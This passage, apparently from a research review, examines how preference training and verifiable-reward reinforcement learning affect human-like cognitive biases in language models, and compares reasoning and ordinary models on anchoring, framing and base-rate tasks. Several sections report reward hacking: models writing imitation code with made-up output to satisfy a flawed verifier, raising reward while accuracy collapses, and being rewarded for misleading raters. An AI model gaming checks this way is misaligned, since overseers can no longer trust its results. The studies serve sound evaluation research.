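Suppose three raters choose the feminist bank teller and one chooses the bank teller, and the detector gives D = 0.5 for the mistaken choices and D = 0.3 for the correct one. The mistaken choices then each get a β of about 0.05, and the correct one gets about 0.95. Fitting the reward model to all four choices now gives the correct answer a reward about 2.6 higher than the mistaken one. With a three-to-one majority against it, the correct answer gets the higher reward whenever its β is more than three times that of each mistaken choice.

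Horter and colleagues tested the method on 29 of the biases in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, reducing each question to a biased and an unbiased option. Their simulated raters chose the biased option three times as often as the unbiased one. The pretrained model, Mistral-7B, chose the unbiased option 42.4% of the time. After training with a fixed β of 1, it did so 1.8% of the time, close to the total collapse into biased choices that the preference formula predicts. With β set separately for each comparison, it chose the unbiased option 67.6% of the time. Other fixed values of β and random ones did no better than a fixed β of 1.

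The detector has to judge the rater's choice as well as the question. On a smaller set of 205 questions, lowering β for every choice on questions likely to provoke a bias left the model at 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. Judging the choice raised it to 54.6%. When a statistically trained rater gets the Linda problem right, that answer is valuable evidence, but lowering β for every choice discounts it.

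The method works only where the detector can recognise the bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 points higher than with ordinary training. For the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. On some biases, the detector systematically confused biased and unbiased answers, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its labels. Without that step, the method would have given mistaken choices more weight than correct ones on those biases.

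Somebody must therefore already know where raters go wrong and which answer they should have preferred. That is easy for the Linda problem, but many of the benchmark's questions have no correct answer, so "unbiased" there means only the option with the lowest bias score. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) disputes that a lower score means better judgement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when a model is more capable than its raters, their systematic errors in judging it are very difficult to predict, and training rewards the model for misleading them whenever it can.

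## When does reward from an automatic checker unlearn a bias?

Human raters can reward a mistake because they make it too. An accurate answer key or proof checker avoids that problem, but it can only select among answers the model already produces. Whether training removes a bias therefore depends on how often the biased answer fails the check and how often the model gives a different answer.

### How the update works

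The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), whose formula Gupta and Joshi give in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. For each question, the model samples a group of G answers. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the group:

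A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative advantage. If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing answer has one of −0.25. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Most versions limit the size of each update, and many penalise the model for moving far from its starting behaviour.

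### Following a cue has to cost reward

Suppose that each question comes with a cue, such as a claim that most people choose option B. In some attempts the model follows the cue, and in others it relies on its own reasoning. The cue is right with probability q and the reasoning with probability a. If the model follows the cue in a share f of its attempts, its average reward is fq + (1 − f)a. The average advantage of following the cue is then:

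q − [fq + (1 − f)a] = (1 − f)(q − a)

Training discourages following the cue if the cue is right less often (q) than the model's reasoning (a), and encourages it if the cue is right more often. For example, suppose the model's reasoning is right 70% of the time (a = 0.7) and the model follows the cue in half of its attempts. If the cue is right half the time (q = 0.5), following it has an average advantage of −0.10 and reasoning has +0.10, so the model learns to ignore the cue. If the cue is right 80% of the time (q = 0.8), following it has an average advantage of +0.05 and reasoning has −0.05, so the model learns to rely on the cue even though the verifier never makes a mistake.

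Dividing by the standard deviation changes the threshold. In this example, with large groups, training would favour the cue once q exceeded about 0.64 instead of 0.70.

Following a cue can also raise reward on some questions and lower it on others. If the cue is right 60% of the time, following it loses reward on questions where the model's own reasoning is right 70% of the time, but gains reward on harder questions where that reasoning is right only 55% of the time. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of question may learn to follow the cue only on the harder ones. Many biases inherited from human text rest on cues that are often useful. For example, most people are right about many factual questions, so a training set with realistic claims about popular opinion could teach a model to follow the majority.

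### An error in every sample leaves nothing to compare

If all eight answers to a question are wrong, every reward is 0, the average is 0, and every advantage is 0 as well. The model learns nothing from that question. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being right, the probability that a group of eight contains at least one right answer is:

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

Only about 8% of groups therefore carry any signal. Sampling 64 answers per question would raise this to 47% but take eight times as much computation. If the chance of a right answer is 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight carry any signal.

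A rare success has a large effect. When one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is +0.875, while each wrong answer's is −0.125. The update makes the right answer more likely, so later groups are more likely to contain one. A model might therefore show no progress on an error for a long time and then lose it quickly.

Gupta and Joshi note that some versions of the algorithm drop groups in which every answer earned the same reward. Dropping them avoids wasted computation, but it doesn't help with questions the model never gets right.

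Errors that nearly all authors share are the hardest to remove with reward from a checker, because a model trained to imitate those authors rarely produces an alternative for the checker to reward. The error in the textbook cab problem should be easier to remove, because some of the model's attempts will probably follow the published solution.

### Training a model to ignore the majority

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, designed Epistemic Independence Training so that following a cue would not increase a model's reward on average. They took 4,637 questions about mathematics, physics, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and used one right and one wrong option for each. To each question they added a claim about majority opinion, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The claim favoured the right option half the time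 and the wrong option the other half, so it gave no information about the answer.

The model sampled eight answers per question. It earned 1 point for a right answer, plus 0.1 for setting out its reasoning in the required format. If the majority claim was wrong, the model gained 0.5 for resisting it or lost 0.5 for following it. If the claim was right, the model lost 0.3 for rejecting it but gained no bonus for agreeing. The table gives the total reward for an answer in the required format.

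| Majority claim | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Right | 1.1 | −0.2 |

A model that always followed the majority would average a reward of 0.35. One that ignored the majority and reasoned correctly 70% of the time would average 0.855. Always choosing the option that the majority rejected would average 0.70, more than a model would earn by reasoning correctly less than about 61% of the time. These rewards therefore somewhat favor opposing the majority when the model is unsure, although Wang and colleagues intended it to ignore the claim.

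They tested the trained models on 432 questions about biology, computer science, economics and health. The tests also included cues absent from training: claims of expert support, irrelevant personal details (such as a person's interest in stamps), and changes in the order of the options. For comparison, they finetuned the same models on demonstrations of correct reasoning for questions with majority claims. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in percent.

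| Measure | Before training | Finetuned on demonstrations | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no cue | 77.0 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| Accuracy, misleading majority claim | 70.1 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Answers unchanged by that claim | 63.6 | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| Accuracy, correct majority claim | 83.8 | 85.2 | 91.9 |
| Accuracy, misleading expert claim | 73.1 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| Answers unchanged by that claim | 68.5 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
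| Accuracy, distraction favouring the wrong option | 45.9 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| Accuracy, distraction favouring the right option | 78.8 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Accuracy, right option listed first | 93.2 | 75.0 | 90.4 |
| Accuracy, right option listed second | 47.7 | 75.0 | 40.9 |

The model became more accurate both when the majority claim was correct and when it was misleading, so it did not simply learn to oppose the majority. In a separate test, it also benefited more than before from true expert claims. Three training runs with different random seeds produced similar resistance to misleading majority claims. Models 2 and 3.5 times its size that lacked this training were less accurate when given misleading majority claims, scoring 72.5% and 75.2%.

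The training transferred unevenly to other cues. Accuracy under misleading expert claims rose by only 2.5 points. The 39.1-point gain under distraction is less certain, because the untrained model's distraction scores are almost identical on the validation and test questions, which cover different subjects. The match may be a copying error. The larger Qwen3-8B gained 5.9 points under distraction.

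Training with rewards did not remove the effect of option order. The model's accuracy differed by 45.5 points between having the right option first and having it second before training, and by 49.5 points after. Finetuning on demonstrations appears to have removed this effect, but the finetuned scores are the same for both positions in every comparison, so Wang and colleagues may have reported a combined score twice. Learning to resist social pressure might not help with this error, because a model can develop it without inheriting it from people.

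Finetuning also did better on some other measures. On the validation questions, the finetuned Qwen3-4B was right 72.4% of the time under misleading majority claims, compared with 68.7% for the model trained with rewards. But finetuning was unreliable in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy with no cue fell from 84.3% to 52.1%, close to guessing. Another method, which trains a model to find patterns that hold both with and without the cue, did better than either under misleading expert claims, with 78.3% accuracy.

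Wang and colleagues also read 50 samples of reasoning from each version of the model. Of the finetuned model's samples, 89% mentioned thinking independently, but only 12% included a worked calculation or argument. For the model trained with rewards, the figures were 72% and 91%. Finetuning may have taught the model to copy the language of independent reasoning without doing the reasoning. However, the two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation.

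Removing parts of the method had more surprising effects. When Wang and colleagues used only misleading majority claims, the model learned to reject the majority, as the formula predicts for a cue that is always wrong. The share of its answers that stayed the same under a correct claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. But when they kept the balanced claims and rewarded only accuracy, the model was about as biased as before training, even though the formula predicts that following a claim that is right half the time should reduce reward. The reduction may have been too small to change the model in 200 steps, but they did not test this.

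In this experiment, an answer key alone was not enough to remove the bias. The researchers had to know which cue was misleading and add a penalty for following it. They did not test anchoring or framing, and their models had at most eight billion parameters. Released reasoning models mostly learn from tasks without deliberately added cues, so their biases need to be measured separately.

### Gains from random rewards

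A model can improve during RLVR even when its rewards don't depend on its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with a reward of 1 or 0 chosen at random for each answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding particular wrong answers raised accuracy by 24.1 points, perhaps because many of those answers were close to correct.

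Much of the improvement came from a habit the model already had. Before this training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It was right in 60.9% of solutions with code and 35.0% of those without. Random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Rewarding the model only for including the word "python" also improved its accuracy.

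The same random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Those models either rarely wrote code or were less accurate when they did. Telling Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to use Python reduced its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Random rewards should cancel out, because a good answer is as likely to have a negative advantage as a positive one. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, the limit on the size of each update, prevents this. With a 20% limit, for instance, a token's probability can rise from 0.02 to at most 0.024 in one update, while a token at 0.85 has no effective limit because 1.2 times 0.85 is more than 1. Common habits can therefore grow more easily than rare ones. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved accuracy.

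This explanation is disputed. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen many of the test problems. It could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, weak and random rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

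In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything directly. They argue that clipping instead makes the model's answers more predictable, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model, so contamination of the Qwen-Math models cannot fully explain such gains. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and settings.

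So a change in bias after RLVR need not come from the verifier's judgements. Almost any reward might strengthen a model's existing tendency to reason carefully, or an existing bias. A comparison with random rewards would help to separate this from the effect of the verifier's judgements. Wang and colleagues did not include one, but their accuracy-only reward failed, which suggests that reinforcement learning by itself did not produce their result.

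### New abilities or better selection?

Shao and colleagues' result is part of a wider dispute about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or makes them better at selecting solutions they could already produce. In 2025 Yue and others compared models before and after RLVR by pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as K increased. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Yue and others proposed that the original models already contain every correct line of reasoning, and that RLVR makes some more common while losing others.

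Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a model with many attempts can guess the answer, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. They counted an attempt as successful only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its original version on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. They found a smaller difference on two easier benchmarks and no improvement on a third that included physics problems.

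The judging model could make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand. Their programming results avoid this problem because running a program leaves much less room for lucky guesses. A model trained with RLVR still outperformed its predecessor on most versions of the programming benchmark, even with many attempts.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, find evidence both for and against the claim that RLVR adds something new to a model. Several published gains shrank or disappeared when they gave the compared models the same number of attempts and the same prompts. But they also cite longer training runs that produced solutions researchers could not obtain by sampling the original model. Whether RLVR adds something new seems to depend on the length of training, the subject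 and what the model learned in pretraining. Research published in 2026 has not settled how often it does.

For many cognitive biases, this dispute matters less than it does for difficult mathematics. A model that sometimes ignores an anchor or uses a base rate correctly already has the necessary ability, so training only has to make the correct response more common. New abilities would matter for an error the model makes in every attempt.

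Better answers can also come with more confident mistakes. Tu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a version trained with more reinforcement learning. On a set of factual questions, V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both models attempted, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better, but it did only modestly well on the questions V3 had declined.

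Imitation can make a model answer too readily even without RLVR. In a similar test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version finetuned on demonstrations of reasoning left 76 and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. The finetuned version's confidence was also further from its accuracy than the original's.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the model used the reasoning it wrote. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of task, and on 19 of them the written reasoning influenced the answer less after training than before. Where that influence was very low, training the model to answer without reasoning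 worked about as well.

An answer key rewards a correct final answer, however the model reached it. A model could therefore stop making a mistake on the training tasks without learning the reasoning that would prevent it elsewhere. If the model's written reasoning never mentions a misleading cue, that is only weak evidence that the cue had no effect. Yu and colleagues increased the influence of the written reasoning on the answer by first finetuning on a small set of good examples, or by adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer.

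### What the checker accepts

A strict checker can accept a correct result that experts did not expect. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations. Over several decades, researchers reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible value to be 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof that month putting the value at exactly 9/4. According to Maier, OpenAI had published a method that reaches this exponent in October, and outside researchers have since proved that result again. The November paper added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

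Lean checks whether each step follows from the previous ones, so a proof can pass regardless of what anyone expected. A model that repeated the common expectation would have answered 2. The proof shows that an AI system went against what experts expected, but not which part of its training made this possible. The expectation was also a reasonable conjecture, not necessarily a cognitive bias.

Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof checker Lean checks the formal statement it receives, which may differ from the intended problem. Other verifiers make mistakes: answer checkers often reject correct answers in an unexpected format, test suites can accept incorrect programs, and language models used as verifiers tend to accept too many answers.

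In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested how such mistakes affect training. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, while deliberately adding errors to an accurate verifier. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved on a single attempt.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
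| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random mistakes by the verifier mostly slowed learning, because right answers still earned more reward on average than wrong ones. The models could learn to avoid a format that the verifier wrongly rejected. For example, when the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

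Wrongly accepting a predictable kind of answer did more harm. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every answer earned a reward after about 50 steps. The advantages were then close to zero, as they are when every answer in a group is wrong, and the models stopped improving. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, since the models could add it to otherwise normal solutions.

The word "python" did more harm. The models began to write imitation code followed by a made-up output, and they lost their ability to do the arithmetic. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how common a rewarded phrase was initially and whether it appeared mostly in right or wrong answers. Phrases that appeared mainly in wrong answers caused collapse if they were common. If they were rare, they usually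 faded away, because correct answers without them also earned rewards.

A verifier can also create a bias. Egashira and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted answers within an equal margin above or below the right one, then removed the margin on one side. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided margin pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The models would not have inherited that bias from human text.

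Using an accurate verifier once every ten steps largely restored learning when the flawed verifier accepted answers within a tolerance or rewarded the word "Certainly". When it rewarded "python", the researchers had to use the accurate verifier every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases the models kept producing the rewarded phrase or near-miss, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

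The answer key may also contain the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi review experiments by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct answers in a key with wrong answers the model had given. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of it was. This resembles a transmission chain in which the checker has the same error as the learner.

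Some developers grade a model against its own most common answer to each question instead of a human answer key. This can remove scattered mistakes, but not those that most of the answers share. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising. Outside checks can help even if they cover only some of the questions. In another experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented this kind of collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

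## Are models trained to reason less biased on the classic tests?

Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive judgment, which people can correct by thinking more carefully. If chain of thought corrects reasoning models' judgments in the same way, these models should be less biased than other models, and their biases should shrink as they think for longer. Kraishan tested both predictions and found no support for either.

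### A test of thinking time

Kraishan took 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models from four developers. The study compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking version of Qwen3 with its instruct version. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, it compared the same weights with thinking on and off. Each reasoning model worked under limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. Ten runs of every version of every question took 12,350 calls in total.

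The size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was slightly larger with reasoning in all four families. The difference ranged from 0.015 for Qwen to 0.056 for GPT-5.1 and averaged 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.249. Reasoning may have made no difference, since a gap at least this large would arise about 16% of the time if it had no effect (p = .157). If reasoning did reduce the bias, the average reduction was probably no more than 0.010.

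The limits poorly predicted how much the models thought. The table shows the average number of thinking tokens they used.

| Model | Thinking off | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only Claude used noticeably more thinking tokens when given a higher limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used, and found no model whose bias reliably shrank as it thought more. The size of Claude's bias stayed about the same, while its signed score moved slightly further from the direction of human bias.

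Averaged over all models and limits, the signed scores differed greatly between biases.

| Bias | Signed score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
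| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Only anchoring and the reversed framing effect were statistically reliable after Kraishan corrected for testing six biases. The interval for loss aversion is wide because the strength of the models' bias varied greatly across its five questions.

The models also did not reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 used about 1,600 tokens per scenario, whereas *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recorded an average of almost 9,000 for the same model on competition mathematics. Kraishan's results cannot show what would happen if a model used that many tokens on a management decision.

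### Why other studies found less anchoring

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, reported that reasoning models were the least anchored of the 11 models tested. The researchers used 100 questions, such as how many fjords Norway has. For 60 questions, the model first judged whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, the anchor. For the other 40, the prompt opened with an irrelevant number. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and exceeded a fixed size.

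By this count, Qwen3 in thinking mode was anchored on 22% of questions, DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, GPT-4o on 27.3% and the smallest model on 60.5%. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o is about two questions, and on the questions with irrelevant numbers DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, at 15% against 12.8%. These models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

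A count of anchored questions can hide smaller effects. For the 60 higher-or-lower questions, Huang and colleagues also calculated an anchoring index:

index = |median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect on the median, and 1 means the median moved as far as the anchor did. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.278 and GPT-4o 0.340, so anchoring was weaker in the reasoning model but still substantial.

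Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models bargain over 161 items from online advertisements. In some negotiations they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They measured how well the buyer did by its utility:

utility = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (highest acceptable price − buyer's target)

In one negotiation over an apartment, the buyer's target price was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. Under the scoring rule, the buyer's highest acceptable price was $2,244. The researchers had warned the buyer about high opening offers, and the seller opened at $2,850. As the buyer, GPT-4o settled at $2,400, a utility of −0.22, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 settled at $1,950, a utility of 0.41.

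The table gives each buyer's average utility in ordinary negotiations and how much it lost when the seller opened high.

| Buyer | Ordinary utility | Loss from high opening price | Loss if warned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 whether or not it was warned. Without a warning, o1 lost as much as GPT-4o. Both reasoning models got better prices even when the seller used no tactic, so they may simply be tougher negotiators. An opening price is also a clue to what the seller hopes to get.

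Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, reported that anchoring persisted in stronger models. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, none of which is a reasoning model, so their result does not contradict the other two studies. Many of the hints, such as a recent stock price or another person's forecast, were also useful, so a sensible forecaster would give them some weight.

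### Framing with and without a right answer

The disagreement about framing has a different cause. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 scenario templates. It measured resistance as the share of a model's answers that did not show the human bias, and concluded that reasoning models resisted framing better than other models of similar size but showed no comparable gain on other biases.

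Their detailed scores are more mixed. The table shows how much higher or lower three reasoning models scored than ordinary models of the same family and size. QwQ learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made the other two by finetuning Qwen and Llama models on text written by DeepSeek-R1, so they learned to reason by imitation.

| Bias | QwQ-32B | Qwen 32B finetuned on R1 | Llama 70B finetuned on R1 |
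|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.053 | +0.005 | −0.026 |
| Availability | +0.013 | −0.008 | +0.009 |
| Confirmation | +0.065 | +0.041 | 0.000 |
| Framing | +0.216 | +0.263 | +0.020 |
| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | +0.040 | +0.105 | −0.111 |
| Loss aversion | +0.110 | +0.058 | +0.058 |
| Representativeness (judging by stereotype) | +0.186 | +0.114 | −0.089 |
| Interpretation (reading meaning into ambiguous events) | +0.168 | +0.108 | +0.125 |

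Reasoning training reduced bias more reliably in the Qwen models than in Llama. QwQ improved on all eight biases, and by nearly as much on representativeness as on framing. The Llama model barely improved on framing and got worse on three other biases.

The two studies also tested framing differently. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. Subtraction gives the right answer: the first surgeon is better, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive. Kraishan's scenarios had no right answer to calculate. Knipper and colleagues' score also treats a model as biased only when it makes the choice people typically make, so it would miss the reversal that Kraishan found.

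### Longer thinking or the training behind it

A reasoning model has had extra training and writes more before it answers than an ordinary model does. Most comparisons change both at once. Takenami and colleagues attribute QwQ's lower anchoring to longer deliberation, but QwQ's training could have changed its judgment even on questions it answers immediately.

Researchers can test longer thinking separately from the training by telling an ordinary model to reason step by step. Lou and Sun found that this did little to reduce anchoring. In one question, GPT-4o had to predict the temperature in Ottawa after seeing last week's reading of 68°F and one person's forecast, which was either 60°F or 76°F. Its average answers to the two versions were 15.3 degrees apart without step-by-step reasoning and 15.9 degrees apart with it.

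Prompted reasoning can even strengthen an error. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly an option's position influenced the choices of four small models. With step-by-step reasoning, the estimate rose from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 and from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1. For Qwen3 it changed from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger preference in the opposite direction.

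Kraishan's tests of Claude and GPT-5.1 provide cleaner evidence about thinking time, because they compared the same weights with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on did not reduce bias in either model. The weights had already been through reasoning training in both settings, so this result does not show that the training failed to reduce bias.

Jhang tested Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings. The model estimated the probability that a person had a certain job, and the probability that the person had both that job and a certain hobby. Asking for both estimates in one prompt, instead of in separate sessions, lowered the second relative to the first by 3.37 percentage points at the low setting and 3.34 at the high one, so the extra reasoning made almost no difference to this effect.

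Trained reasoning helps much more than prompted reasoning on tasks that reward calculation. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes a game in which players gather evidence over several rounds and then draw a conclusion. As the number of rounds grew, accuracy rose by an average of 40 percentage points in the eight model configurations with extended reasoning, 29.4 points more than the gain with prompted step-by-step reasoning. Training probably explains part of the difference, although extended reasoning may also have produced longer chains of thought.

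To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would need to compare a reasoning model that answers immediately with a related model that never had that training. Kraishan could not do this with DeepSeek-R1, which kept thinking even when told not to. Dang and colleagues prevented this by inserting a line that ended the model's thinking before it began. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1's immediate answers were right 3.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% after reasoning. Running Kraishan's scenarios in the same way, and comparing the results with DeepSeek-V3's, would come much closer to separating the effect of the training from the effect of thinking before answering.

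### Which biases have fallen furthest?

If training with an answer key caused the progress, biases should have fallen most on questions with a computable answer, because those are the only questions where a biased answer can reduce the model's reward.

Base-rate neglect fits this prediction. Jhang wrote 24 scenarios in which a test with known error rates flags something, and asked models for the probability that the flag was correct. With a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the right answers are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4% for base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. All six model configurations came close to the right answers when asked for a single number. These included Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, so a model does not need to reason at length to do well. The clear layout of the numbers may have helped. In a small follow-up with four problems told as stories, Qwen3-8B missed the right answer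 by an average of 29.9 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini by 10.9.

The conjunction fallacy, rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone, has also become less common. People make this error in the Linda problem, and it is easy to identify without knowing the true probabilities. On Jhang's new character sketches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting on average gave the conjunction a lower probability than its less likely part, even in separate sessions. These averages can hide individual mistakes, and GPT-5 still made the error in almost a fifth of judgments in the experiment Jhang cites.

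Belief bias in syllogisms is probably another bias that reasoning training could reduce, because a program can check whether a conclusion follows. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) predates reasoning models, and the comparison of tuned models by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues stopped at GPT-4, so neither shows what reasoning training does to this bias.

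Anchoring has been more persistent. All seven of Kraishan's models showed it, whereas Jhang found that random numbers had almost no effect on the strongest models. Jhang's questions had factual answers that the models had often learned, while Kraishan's required judgments, such as how to divide a budget. In an experiment by Owusu and Feldman (2026), summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, models resisted anchors when they were confident in their answers and were swayed when they were unsure, whether or not those answers were correct. Better knowledge could therefore reduce anchoring on factual questions without reducing it on open ones.

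Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Jhang asked models how likely an outcome was, then told them in a separate session that it had happened and asked for an estimate based on the original situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower probabilities after learning the outcome, the opposite of the human error. The instruction to ignore the outcome may have contributed, since Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher without it. The questions came from a public collection, so familiarity with them could also have affected the results.

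In tests of framing and loss aversion, the right answer depends on the question. A person can compare gains and losses by average payoff, but may reasonably prefer a smaller, safer amount. Kraishan suggests that models trained to give rational-sounding answers may have learned to maximise the average payoff, which would look like reversed loss aversion. The study did not test this explanation.

Human-like biases have weakened or disappeared in models, both on questions that have a right answer and on questions that don't. Models now tend to give answers close to the right one when it can be computed, at least on clearly specified problems. Several of the biases on questions with no right answer have reversed. These results are consistent with verifiers having corrected the checkable errors, but larger models, better training text and memorised solutions could have done the same.

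### First impressions and probable answers

Reasoning models also make errors that don't resemble the biases in psychology textbooks. Dang and colleagues found that a model's first guess, which it may never write down, can prolong its reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1's immediate answer to a counting question was 2. The model soon reached the correct answer, 3, in its reasoning but kept rechecking.

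To measure this, the researchers forced each model to answer each question immediately 64 times and compared those guesses with its answer after reasoning. They then split the questions into halves by the size of the gap between the guesses and the reasoned answer. Across three models and three kinds of task, reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap. Within each task, the models first reached an answer after about the same time whatever the size of the gap, which suggests that the extra length did not come from harder questions.

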